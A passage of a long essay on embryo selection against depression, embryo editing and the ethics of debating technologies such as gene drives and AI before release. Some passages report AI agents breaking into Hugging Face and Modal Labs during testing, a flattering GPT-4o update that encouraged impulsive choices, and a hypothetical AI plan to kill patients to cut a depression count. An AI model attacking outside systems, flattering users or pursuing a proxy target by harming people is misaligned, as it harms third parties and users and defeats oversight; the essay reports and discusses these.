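With current scores, depression is much harder to select against than diabetes. Herasight's diabetes score explains up to 21 per cent of liability. If both parents have type 2 diabetes, the company estimates that choosing among ten embryos would reduce the child's risk from about 50 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent.

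### Advertising the same benefit

A company can make the same benefit look much bigger by advertising a 29 per cent reduction in risk instead of a reduction of 4.3 percentage points. It could also compare the best embryo with the worst. In the example, the worst embryo, which has the highest score, would have a risk of about 20 per cent, so the best embryo's risk is 46 per cent lower. But parents who decline the test would get the worst embryo only one time in five.

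Nucleus Genomics, a rival of Herasight, made this sort of comparison for intelligence in September 2026, when its founder announced that its model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to the company's white paper, that is the gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos, and choosing the highest over an average one would add about 7 points. A week before the announcement, the advertising industry's watchdog had recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately pick the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal.

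Herasight found another flattering comparison on the website of Genomic Prediction, which advertised a 38 per cent reduction in diabetes risk from choosing among five embryos. According to the small print, the calculation used unrelated people. Herasight estimated the reduction among siblings at about 27 per cent. The advertised figure is larger by a factor of about 1.4, or the square root of two, as one would expect if siblings have half the variance. In each case the company's proxy is the number it advertises, which it can increase by choosing a different comparison without helping any child.

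### What else the score selects

Choosing embryos for a low depression score may also select for other traits. In *The New Eugenics Companies*, Turkheimer asks what would happen if everybody used a very effective depression score to choose embryos. He thinks nobody has any idea, given the unwanted traits that breeders have produced in farm animals.

O'Malley worries in particular about losing sensitivity. She names Abraham Lincoln, Vincent van Gogh, Leonard Cohen and Sinéad O'Connor as people whose gifts the world needed, even if a susceptibility to depression came with them. Famous examples are poor evidence of a genetic link, because they leave out cheerful artists and the many depressed people who never made art. A similar worry about bipolar disorder has slightly more support. According to a paper described by VUMC News, the news service of Vanderbilt University Medical Center, there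 is some suggestion that the disorder is linked to above-average intelligence and creativity, and choosing embryos with low scores for it could reduce creativity in the children.

Herasight takes the opposite view. According to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, the company found that variants rarely protect against one disease while raising the risk of another. More often, selecting against one disease lowers the risk of others. For example, an embryo with a low risk of schizophrenia also tends to have a lower risk of severe depression and bipolar disorder.

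The two sides are partly talking about different traits. Herasight's finding is about diseases, so it is a good answer to someone who fears that less depression will mean more diabetes. It doesn't answer O'Malley's concern about sensitivity, which isn't a disease. Few people have tried to measure sensitivity in the hundreds of thousands of volunteers that a polygenic score requires.

Even if such a link exists, its effect on one child would be small. Suppose, for illustration, that the genetic influences on depression and on artistic ability have a correlation of 0.3 and that the two traits are equally heritable. Choosing the embryo with the lowest depression score out of five would then reduce artistic ability by about $0.3 \times 0.198$, or 0.06 standard deviations, which is too little for a parent to notice. But if every couple made the same choice, the number of people whose artistic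 ability is more than two standard deviations above today's average would fall by about 13 per cent. Small changes in an average have their largest proportional effect at the extremes, where people like Lincoln and van Gogh presumably are. The true correlation is unknown and could be zero or negative.

A broader goal helps here, as it did when Muir counted the eggs of a whole cage. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a sympathetic account whose author declares conflicts of interest, describes indexes that combine many diseases according to their effects on length and quality of life. Parents who use one are less likely to trade a small gain on depression for a large loss elsewhere, but they also get less protection from depression. If the index has a correlation of 0.3 with a low depression score, choosing the best of five embryos reduces the risk in the example only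 from 15 to about 13.6 per cent. The index also still omits everything that isn't a disease.

### Editing an embryo

Embryo selection can only choose among the combinations of variants that the parents happen to produce. Editing could, in theory, change many variants in the same embryo and have very large effects.

If the 635 places in the depression study contribute equally to the 5.8 per cent, and half of all copies at each place are the version that raises risk, each risky copy raises liability by about 0.0135 standard deviations. Replacing 15 of them would lower liability as much as choosing among five embryos. Replacing 100 would reduce a 15 per cent risk to less than 1 per cent, which choosing among sibling embryos could not do with current scores.

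That calculation depends on assumptions that are much harder to defend than those behind selection. An association shows only that people with a certain variant have depression more often. The variant may have no effect and lie near the one that does. This hardly matters when parents choose an embryo, because neighbouring variants usually pass to the child together, but editing the wrong variant brings no benefit. The calculation also assumes that the effects of 100 changes add up, although nobody has seen a person with all 100, and that none of the changes has other effects. Even one intended change has been hard to make correctly, as in the twins whose CCR5 gene He Jiankui edited.

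But research on editing embryos is advancing. In June 2026, a team led by Dieter Egli, a geneticist at Columbia University, reported editing human zygotes, or single-cell embryos. The team used a technique called base editing at two places in the DNA (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). Ordinary CRISPR editing cuts both strands of the DNA, and a cell that repairs the cut badly can lose part of a chromosome. Base editing chemically changes one letter without cutting both strands. The team wanted to show that the technique could avoid the damage seen in earlier embryo experiments. It was not developing a treatment, and none of the embryos became a baby. The paper had not yet gone through peer review.

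A base editor avoids the danger of cutting both DNA strands, but it can still alter a neighbouring letter or a similar sequence elsewhere. If it keeps working after the zygote divides, only some cells may carry the change, so a clinic that tests a few cells cannot be sure about the rest. The child could also pass any error on to their descendants.

More edits would increase these risks. If each edit had a 1 per cent chance of causing a harmful error, 15 edits would have a 14 per cent chance of causing at least one, and 100 edits would have a 63 per cent chance. The real rate could be far lower, but it would have to be extremely low to justify making 100 edits to prevent an illness that 85 per cent of children would never have had.

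Alexis Komor, a pioneer of genome editing, called the study a "gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements". Nucleus Genomics, the company that advertised 14 IQ points, supports the research, which makes her concern easier to understand. Editing two sites is still far from producing a child with a low risk of depression.

### Treating people and choosing who exists

A woman who recovers from depression is better off than she was. It is much harder to say who is better off when parents choose one embryo over another. Suppose a couple has two embryos, one with a high genetic risk score for depression and one with a low score, and transfers the low-scoring one. The child who is born isn't happier than he would otherwise have been, because otherwise he would not have existed. The other embryo hasn't been made better off either. Philosophers call this puzzle the non-identity problem.

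If the couple instead transfers the embryo with the high score and their daughter becomes depressed, she can't complain that they should have made her life easier by choosing differently, because a different choice would have produced somebody else. As long as she finds her life worth living, it is hard to say that the choice harmed her.

One response is that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone in particular. A generation in which 107 of every 1,000 people become depressed contains less misery than one in which 150 do, even if the two generations are made up of different people. Many people find this convincing, and it would be odd to call the reduction worthless. But similar reasoning gave the town's replacement plan its high score, since that plan also exchanged unhappy people for happier ones.

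Choosing between embryos is enormously different morally from the replacement plan, which killed people who had friends and plans for the next day, because an embryo has had no experiences. The difference is much smaller for anyone who believes that an embryo has the moral status of a child. The Christian Institute takes that view in the title of *New genetic test assists the destruction of kids who may develop depression*. This objection applies to much of IVF, which usually leaves unused embryos even without a depression test. The test adds a reason not to use a particular embryo, and it may encourage couples to create more.

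Editing an embryo is closer to treatment than selecting one is. If a doctor changes a few letters of DNA in a zygote and it grows into a child, most people would say the edit lowered that child's risk of depression. In practice, a clinic would probably edit several embryos and transfer the one with the fewest errors, so it would still be selecting among embryos.

The distinction matters when the goal is to reduce depression in a population. Suppose that ten babies are born each year in the town that wanted to eradicate depression, and that every couple uses IVF and chooses the embryo with the lowest depression score from a set of five. After 25 years, about 11 fewer of the 250 people born would ever become depressed than if the couples had not selected embryos. This would not help any of the original 100 patients. An official judged only by the number of people with depression in the future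 could still present it as progress, and might prefer it to a clinic for people who are ill now.

But the research behind the scores can help those patients. The 2025 study found that the genetic associations were concentrated around the targets of existing antidepressants, and it suggested other drugs that might treat depression. A better drug would help people already alive as well as their children, without anyone having to choose between embryos.

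### What parents may reasonably want

A couple in an IVF clinic with five healthy embryos has to choose one to transfer first. If they ignore the scores for depression risk, they leave the decision to chance or to how the embryos look under a microscope. That doesn't seem more respectful to the embryos, and it gives up a possible reduction in suffering.

The argument is stronger for families with a history of depression. If that history puts a child's risk at 30 per cent, using the same score to choose among five embryos would reduce it to roughly 23 per cent. A father who has spent years unable to get out of bed may think that reduction worthwhile, and he knows more about what the illness is like than most of the people who would forbid him to choose.

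Herasight told Michigan Public (2026) that its customers are people who "don't want to simply roll the dice". A woman interviewed in CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* had tried to conceive for 18 months before turning to IVF, and paid Nucleus about $10,000. She wanted the best chance of a healthy baby, not to design her child's appearance, and saw the scores as one more tool. Her doctor stressed that the results guaranteed nothing. Given honest figures like these, many people would leave the decision to the parents, as they do the decision to have children.

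### What disabled people and other critics object to

It's Been a Minute's *Can doctors test embryos for autism?* (2026) discusses how this kind of screening relates to ideas about whose lives are meaningful. Disability advocates have accused Herasight of encouraging a modern form of eugenics. Parents who reject an embryo because of its depression score treat one prediction about a possible person as a reason not to have that person. Someone who lives with depression may take this to mean that the world would have been better with somebody else in her place.

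Supporters can reply that wanting a healthy child does not insult ill people, just as taking folic acid during pregnancy to prevent spina bifida does not insult people who have it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because folic acid protects a child the woman is already expecting, while selection replaces one possible child with another. Depression is also hard to judge from outside. The same score covers someone who has one severe episode at 24 and someone who is ill for most of his life, and the first may look back on a very good life. Companies strengthen the objection when they market embryo selection as a way to "have your best baby", as Nucleus does, because the slogan ranks children rather than illnesses.

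Historical eugenics relied heavily on state power, including forced sterilisation. Parents who freely buy a test are in a very different position, but they can still feel pressure to buy it. Once most of a couple's friends have screened their embryos, declining may start to look negligent, and relatives may blame the couple if their child becomes ill. O'Malley asks what happens if parents borrow the money for screening and the child develops depression anyway. On the optimistic figures above, more than one in ten screened children would develop depression. Parents who believed they had paid to prevent the illness might be slower to notice it.

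Price adds to the unfairness, because if only wealthy couples can afford the tests, depression may become more concentrated among people with less money for treatment. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* argues that the whole field needs much more regulation. Rules could at least require companies to report absolute risks for siblings of the customers' own ancestry, which would prevent some of the misleading comparisons while leaving the choice to parents.

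A couple who already need IVF take on little extra medical risk by looking at the scores. A fertile couple who choose IVF only for the test expose the woman to hormone injections and an operation to collect her eggs, all to lower the child's risk of depression by perhaps 2 to 4 percentage points. The trade-off is much worse for fertile couples, yet selection on a large scale would depend on them. If one birth in 50 came from a screened embryo, the lifetime risk for the whole generation would fall only from 15 to about 14.9 per cent.

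## The argument for debate before deployment

Many scientists, ethicists and AI developers think that people whose decisions could affect many others should discuss their plans before acting. A couple who choose among five embryos mostly affect their own family, but a laboratory that releases a gene drive can change the mosquitoes in several countries, and a company that updates a chatbot changes it for everyone who uses it. These experts disagree about who should take part in the discussion and whether work should stop in the meantime.

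### Deliberation, risk assessment, moratoriums and consent

Early deliberation is organised discussion of a technology's effects and purposes before deployment. The participants can be experts, people who live near a planned release, or a cross-section of the public. In *Does Gene Editing in the Wild Require Broad Public Deliberation?*, Gregory Kaebnick of the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, sets a high standard for public deliberation. The participants must represent the citizenry, weigh the arguments together and influence policy. This excludes referendums, because voters need not discuss anything, and panels of professors, because they don't represent the citizenry.

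Risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It can estimate the chance that a modified mosquito will breed with a related species, but it cannot determine whether people should eliminate a species. Kaebnick thinks regulators often give such moral questions little weight.

A moratorium pauses work whether or not any debate takes place. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who proposed building gene drives with CRISPR, wants public discussion of every project that uses one. Yet he was among more than a hundred scientists who signed an open letter in 2018 against a proposed United Nations moratorium, according to VICE's *This Gene Technology Could Change the World* (2019).

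Individual consent works for surgery because one patient can refuse an operation without stopping another from having it. It doesn't work for releasing genetically modified mosquitoes in a town, because they fly into every garden, so neighbours who want the release and neighbours who don't can't both get their way. Debate can give both sides a hearing, but one side will still have to live with a decision it opposed.

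### Four premises

The argument for early deliberation has four premises:

1. Designers overlook some effects of what they make.
2. People outside the design group can see some of these effects.
3. Correcting a mistake costs more after release than before.
4. People who will bear the risk have a claim to be heard.

The first three say that deliberation leads to better results, and they can be put into one condition. Let $h$ be the probability that discussion uncovers a fault that would otherwise have gone into the release. Let $C_b$ and $C_a$ be the costs of dealing with that fault before and after release, and let $K$ be the cost of the discussion, including any benefits lost to delay. Discussion is then worth its cost if

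$$h\,(C_a - C_b) > K.$$

Suppose a discussion has a 1-in-20 chance of uncovering a fault that would cost £10,000 to fix before deployment. The discussion is worth at most £1,000 if the fault would cost £30,000 to fix after deployment, but nearly £5 million if it would cost £100 million. Most objections to early deliberation are about the size of one of these quantities.

The fourth premise doesn't depend on them. A defendant has a right to speak even if the judge has seen all the evidence, and people downwind of a release may have a similar right even if they have nothing new to tell the scientists.

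Esvelt gives a good example of the first two premises in *We can change the DNA of an entire species*, an episode of the podcast Should This Exist? His laboratory wanted to reduce Lyme disease on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard by altering the white-footed mice that infect ticks. One idea was to make ticks fall off the mice. At a public meeting, a woman who said she had no PhD asked whether those ticks would bite people instead. Esvelt's team had never thought of this, and he considered the oversight inexcusable.

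The answer seems to be no, because there would still be plenty of ordinary mice to bite. The question therefore exposed a gap in the team's thinking but not a danger. It is also a single anecdote from someone who believes in such meetings. The factory inspectors' warnings about asbestos are stronger evidence, because the harm was real. But inspectors are hardly ordinary outsiders, and the people in charge ignored them, so asking outsiders is of little use unless somebody has to answer them.

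### What the biologists ask for

Esvelt thought of CRISPR gene drives in 2013 and published the idea in 2014, before building one, so that others could criticise it first. When his group built one in yeast, it built a second drive at the same time to overwrite the first. He wants other researchers to announce such work before they start, ask a community whether it is interested, begin with a small local trial, and keep commercial companies out of the field for now. This asks a great deal of scientists, because academic careers reward the first laboratory to publish and most laboratories therefore keep their plans secret.

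On the islands, Esvelt offered to drop the project if the residents weren't interested. They wanted it but preferred to avoid a gene drive, so his team began working on mice that make antibodies against Lyme disease and pass this ability to their young. The residents' views changed the design, although an epidemiologist who worked with Esvelt told VICE that a gene drive would probably have been much easier.

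In *Homo Sapiens 2.0?*, Jamie Metzl, who writes about the future of genetics, calls for a "species-wide conversation" on human genetic enhancement that includes opponents, enthusiasts and the great majority who don't know that enhancement has begun. His reason is partly strategic, since he expects a backlash that will overwhelm the benefits if a few people start a genetic revolution without asking anyone else. He admits that the conversation could also help opponents obstruct promising work on cancer. In his outline, he doesn't explain who would organise the conversation or how it would lead to a decision.

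Kaebnick's proposal is more modest and easier to carry out. He wants a cross-section of the public to produce general guidance, for example on whether eliminating a species is different from altering one. Individual releases would usually not need a national debate, but the people living nearby should be able to discuss and reject a proposal. He considers broad deliberation highly desirable but not compulsory. Until it happens, he wants developers to work in public and in stages, with a chance to stop at each stage.

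### What people in AI ask for

The main appeals in AI put less emphasis on debate. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement on superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists some of its unusually varied signatories. The statement asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

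Its supporters disagree about what to call it. Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). A signatory writing in Asia Times calls it a global ban, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* calls it a moratorium. Whatever the name, it would stop the work until both conditions were met.

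Public buy-in is also different from public debate, because people can approve of something without discussing it. The institute published a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A poll records what people think when asked, and they might think differently after a weekend of hearing both sides. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have based this on the finding that only 5 per cent support today's unregulated development, but people can want rules and still want the technology.

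The next appeal came from inside the companies, in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026 and reported by Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter, which the blogger thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needs them. It calls for neither an immediate slowdown nor a public debate. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, added that democratic decisions are impossible if the public and policymakers lack information about what the companies are doing.

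Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse as much as AI experts disagree about catastrophe, someone would close the bridge immediately.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, signed the letter and soon went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that September, calls for companies to slow the improvement of their models now. He proposes three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree, with government help, on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He mentions that slower progress would leave more time for "the necessary public deliberations", but none of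 his three steps includes them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggests turning much of this into law, with compulsory risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI. He still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three US state AI safety laws also urged the companies to coordinate.

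Esvelt, Metzl and Kaebnick want public debate, while the July letter and Amodei mainly call for time and expert oversight. The October statement calls for public approval as well as scientific agreement. A delay doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the time for discussion. Amodei similarly thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have done much with the extra months. Models were then too weak to deceive anybody in a sustained way, so researchers could not have learned much from them about how to prevent such deception.

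### Too early to know, too late to change

The third premise is a reason to hold the discussion early, while a technology is still easy to change, but at that stage people don't know what it will do. This is one half of Collingridge's dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. The other half is that by the time the technology's effects are clear, businesses, laws and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

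In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), Stilgoe says Henry Ford could not have imagined the world his cars would create within fifty years. By then, they had reshaped large parts of America. Maynard, who studies risk at Arizona State University, thinks people can anticipate "very little indeed" about a technology's future, though they can put plausible limits on it.

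Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, replies that anticipation is meant to prepare for the future, not predict it. He thinks carmakers could have foreseen some of the harm by talking to regulators and civil society at the time. That is easy to say with hindsight, and he doesn't give an example of a conversation that would have revealed the harm. But preparation can be useful even when prediction fails, because a designer can make something easier to change without knowing why people will want to change it.

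Esvelt's "daisy drive" is a gene drive built along these lines. It consists of a series of linked parts that disappear over the generations, so the drive eventually stops spreading. People can see the advantage of this without foreseeing a particular harm. On the Esvelt podcast, the comedian Baratunde Thurston imagined an edit that made mice produce far more droppings, followed by a second edit to fix the first, and asked what the back-up plan was. He knew no more than anyone else about what would go wrong, but his question was a good one because the answer affects how serious a mistake will be after release ($C_a$ in the formula).

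Testing doesn't remove the dilemma. In *Issues in Science and Technology*'s "Socrates Untenured," the philosopher Christopher Preston points out that a field test can be too small for researchers to learn enough or so big that it is dangerous. With gene drives, researchers can miss rare resistance in a cage trial, but they can't recall mosquitoes after releasing them into the wild.

Preston also sees limits to what the public can contribute. Anyone can ask whether a modified insect will harm other species, but it takes scientists to find out. He thinks the public has a special role in questions that no experiment can answer, such as how far people should redesign the living world. People can start debating these questions before anyone knows the technology's effects. Kaebnick cautions that views about the proper relationship between people and nature, though they matter deeply to many citizens,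 are arguably less central to a liberal democracy than freedom and equality. A government could consider these views carefully and still decide that preventing malaria is more important.

### Distant dangers and present ones

Another objection is that early deliberation draws attention to spectacular dangers that may never arise and away from ordinary ones that already exist. Maynard worried in 2017 that spending millions on hypothetical superintelligence could lead people to miss smaller, nearer catastrophes. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Is AI the End of the World as We Know It?* reports that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru makes a similar complaint about talk of a "machine-god" and would rather discuss autonomous weapons and damage to the climate. Some critics also suspect that companies exaggerate their systems' powers to attract investors or to avoid blame when the systems do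 harm.

The same article describes a danger that already exists without superintelligence. According to CNN, an American military analyst used AI to help write a report claiming that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was entirely false, and US forces nearly boarded the ship before someone checked the report.

The objection is a good one when time is short. If the town from the depression example spends most of a two-hour meeting on the AI's plan to kill the patients, the town may never ask who can edit the records. But a remote scenario can also raise a useful question about the present. Someone worried about that plan may ask for an independent check on the patients, which would also catch falsified forms. One way to test an imagined danger is therefore to ask whether it would change anything the organisers could decide now.

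Speculative dangers can also become real, sometimes quickly. In 2017, a swarm of AI agents attacking a company on its own initiative would have sounded like science fiction, but it happened in 2026.

### Who speaks for the public

Open meetings attract people who have strong opinions and the time to attend. A well-organised group can dominate a meeting, and a politician may then mistake its views for the public's. Kaebnick thinks both supporters and opponents of gene editing have arguably spread disinformation, so he doesn't trust referendums or public comment periods to show what people would think if they were well informed. He prefers smaller groups that represent the population and have time to examine the evidence. Random selection makes it harder for one side to dominate such a group, but the organisers still choose the question and the experts.

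Companies can also capture a debate. Maynard says that innovators tend to define risk in ways that suit them. His hypothetical example is the maker of a very expensive drug that talks about the drug's few side effects but not about the people who can't afford it. Stilgoe sees the same habit in discussions of self-driving cars, where engineers like to debate which person a car should hit if it can't avoid a crash. That question suits them because they can treat it as a programming problem. It leaves out what kind of transport a city's residents want, a question that would require engineers to share control with those residents.

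Insiders have useful knowledge, but they aren't a representative sample of the public or even of their colleagues. According to a count quoted by thezvi, about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed the July letter soon after it appeared, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. The staff numbers came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are approximate. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen the letter.

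### What delay costs

People who could benefit from a technology go without it while others debate it. Esvelt feels strongly about this in the case of malaria. VICE reports his rough estimate that a single mistake of his could lead to between 25,000 and 2.5 million deaths, mostly of children, if it prevented the use of a gene drive against the disease.

The article describes the range as the number of people who could die of malaria in the next ten years, but at the 2024 rate of 610,000 deaths a year, that total would be about 6 million. The range makes more sense as the number of deaths that a drive would have prevented. If a drive could prevent every malaria death, 25,000 deaths would correspond to a delay of about two weeks and 2.5 million to about four years. If it could prevent only a quarter of them, the delays would be about two months and 16 years. The article doesn't explain the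 calculation, so the estimate is best taken as an illustration of how quickly deaths add up during a delay.

Debate could also prevent delay, because Esvelt most fears an accident or a careless remark that turns the public against gene drives. Jennifer Kuzma, who studies the governance of biotechnology, told VICE that one patient's death in a 1999 gene therapy trial slowed that field by at least a decade. Suppose that an accident would delay gene drives by ten years, and that a year of debate reduces the probability of an accident by $\Delta$. The debate takes one year and saves $10\Delta$ years on average, so it brings the benefits sooner only if it reduces the probability by more than 10 percentage points, which few public meetings could reliably do.

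But debate can take place while laboratory research continues. Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials of its gene drive by 2030, so a debate that finishes before then need not delay them. The calculation also leaves out any direct harm from the accident, which would strengthen the case for debate, and the possibility that the debate provokes the backlash, which would weaken it.

The fourth premise applies to people with malaria too. Esvelt says an inventor is responsible for a technology's unintended consequences, but also for problems he could have solved and chose not to because he feared such consequences. A meeting that hears from people who worry about modified mosquitoes should also hear from parents whose children have died of malaria. The hardest choices most need deliberation, but they are often also the ones where waiting does the most harm, and Kaebnick sees no way to avoid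 this tension.

Delaying AI could also do harm. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, and AI were slowed by a year or two, a great many people would die of diseases that could have been cured. He still supports slowing it, because he thinks the extra time would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Both the cures and the reduced risk are predictions, and he has a commercial interest in people believing that AI could bring the cures.

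Another difficulty is that AI develops faster than political institutions can deliberate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares these institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A citizens' assembly that spent two years discussing one AI model would report long after the company had replaced that model. This is a good reason to ask the public for general rules, as Kaebnick suggests, instead of a verdict on each product.

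### When one group goes ahead alone

Suppose that ten laboratories could each release a certain gene drive, and that the drive would do more harm than good. Each laboratory studies the question separately, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the release is a good idea. The probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

Suppose twenty laboratories each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmful technology safe and deploying it. The chance that at least one deploys it is 64 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if no one is reckless or malicious, because the laboratory that acts is the one with the most optimistic estimate.

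If the ten laboratories compared their conclusions and released the gene drive only when at least six were in favour, the probability of a mistaken release would fall to about three in a million. The real improvement would be smaller, since scientists with similar training tend to make similar errors, which is a reason to include people with different backgrounds. But the rule works only if every laboratory follows it, and Esvelt was alarmed to realise that one researcher could build a gene drive alone.

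Public discussion can add to the danger by giving ideas to people who would misuse them. When the podcast host asked Esvelt how someone might use a gene drive as a weapon, he refused to discuss it on the air. He wants researchers to be open about what they plan to release into other people's surroundings, but not about the most effective ways to cause harm.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Esvelt thinks the public should be able to block the development and use of gene drives. This is workable on an island with one town meeting. But suppose a beneficial drive would spread through ten countries, each with a veto and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing. The same arithmetic then gives a 40 per cent chance that the drive is blocked and people go on dying of malaria. A majority vote would make this much less likely, but the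 mosquitoes would then fly into countries that voted against releasing them.

AI companies face a related problem. In the unilateralist's curse, the group that goes ahead believes it is doing good. An AI company may know that the industry is moving too fast but keep going because it expects its rivals to keep going too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company would be better off if all of them slowed down, but each does worse if it slows down alone. Comparing opinions doesn't solve this, because the companies may already agree that they should slow down. They need a way to check that the others are keeping their promises, which is one purpose of Amodei's evaluators.

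Governments are in a similar position. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold China back. The two countries have since set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't limit either side.

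### Releasing in stages and learning from use

The main alternative to early debate is to release something on a small scale, watch what happens and correct it. In OpenAI's version, called iterative deployment, the company releases a series of increasingly capable models so that it and society can learn from each one. A broader view, permissionless innovation, is that people should be free to try new things unless opponents show that serious harm is likely.

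There are good arguments for deploying a technology first and debating it afterwards. Millions of people will use a product in ways its designers never considered, revealing effects that prior discussion would miss. Early release also gives others time to adapt. A teacher can adjust her homework assignments to a chatbot she has seen, but it is hard to prepare for one that exists only in a company's plans. Nobody can prove a product safe before release, and requiring inventors to do so favours established companies that can afford to wait. The harm from such a rule is also easy to overlook, because the patients who would have benefited from an abandoned drug don't know who they are.

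Amodei's remarks about 2023 support part of this case. He says that studying the risks of advanced AI on the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, which exist because companies kept building them.

Learning from use works best when developers can reverse the release, harm shows up quickly, and the harm falls mainly on people who chose to take part. The next table applies these conditions to four releases.

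| Release | Can the developer reverse it? | Does harm show up quickly? | Does it fall mainly on people who chose to take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flattering GPT-4o update | Yes, in about a day | Yes, within days | Mostly |
| A chatbot that gives harmful advice to 2 users in 100 | Yes, once somebody notices | No | Mostly |
| An AI model that anyone can download | No | It depends on who uses it | No |
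| A gene drive designed to keep spreading | No | Perhaps not for years | No |

The GPT-4o update comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Iterative deployment worked fairly well in that case, though restoring the old model could not undo an impulsive decision that the new one had encouraged. In the second case, the company could fix the chatbot in a day but might not learn for a year that it needed fixing. The gene drive meets none of the conditions. Even a small open-air trial of a drive that spreads by itself could become the full release.

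Many supporters of deliberation also want to proceed in stages. Kaebnick builds on a plan from the US National Academies in which gene drive research moves from the laboratory to confined trials and then to an open release, with a decision at each step about whether to continue. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who decides. Under iterative deployment, the company usually decides, and it has already spent money that it wants to recover.

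Kaebnick also points out that a first release sets a precedent. Once modified organisms are in the wild, discussion shifts from whether to use the technology to how to use it. Deployment in small steps can therefore settle whether to use the technology without anyone having asked, even if every step was harmless.

### Harm before release

Early deliberation and staged release are both usually planned around the public launch, but in 2026 some of the harm came earlier. OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they broke into Hugging Face and, according to Axios, at least one other company, Modal Labs. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A debate about whether to offer these systems to customers would have come too late to protect the companies they attacked.

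Elon Musk's response to Amodei has the same weakness. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This would protect people from anyone who might misuse those capabilities, but it would not protect a company that a model attacks during testing.

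Esvelt thinks biologists shouldn't even build something that could spread by itself if it escaped from a laboratory. He was concerned about a 2015 experiment in San Diego, in which researchers made a CRISPR gene drive that turned fruit flies yellow. They took precautions and no harm came of it, but an escaped fly could have spread the change to the local population. A project like this needs outside scrutiny before researchers make the first fly, because a laboratory accident could have the same effect as a deliberate release.

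The equivalent moment in AI is the first training run or test in which a system could affect computers outside the company. Companies run too many tests for the public to discuss each one, but a representative group could help decide in advance which kinds of test need strict isolation, how much risk to outsiders is acceptable and whom a company must tell when something escapes. Specialists could then check whether individual tests follow the rules. Amodei wants his evaluators to examine training as well as finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

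That depends on what the companies let them see. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. But in December 2026, thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were not giving evaluators full employee access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

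## What scrutiny before release has found and missed

Outside evaluators are worth having if they find faults that a company's own staff would have missed. The clearest test would be to assign half of several hundred similar projects at random to outside scrutiny and compare the harms in each half some years later. Most of the evidence comes from single meetings, interviews and tests, with little to compare them to. Nobody learns whether a project stopped after scrutiny would have done harm, and a project that was approved and did no harm may have had no faults to find.

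### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species in a test tube and multiply this "recombinant DNA" in bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the fear that altered *E. coli* might transmit cancer.

In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to pause some of these experiments, and most complied. The following February, an international group met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. Russo, writing 25 years later, describes the participants as an elite group of scientists, policymakers and journalists.

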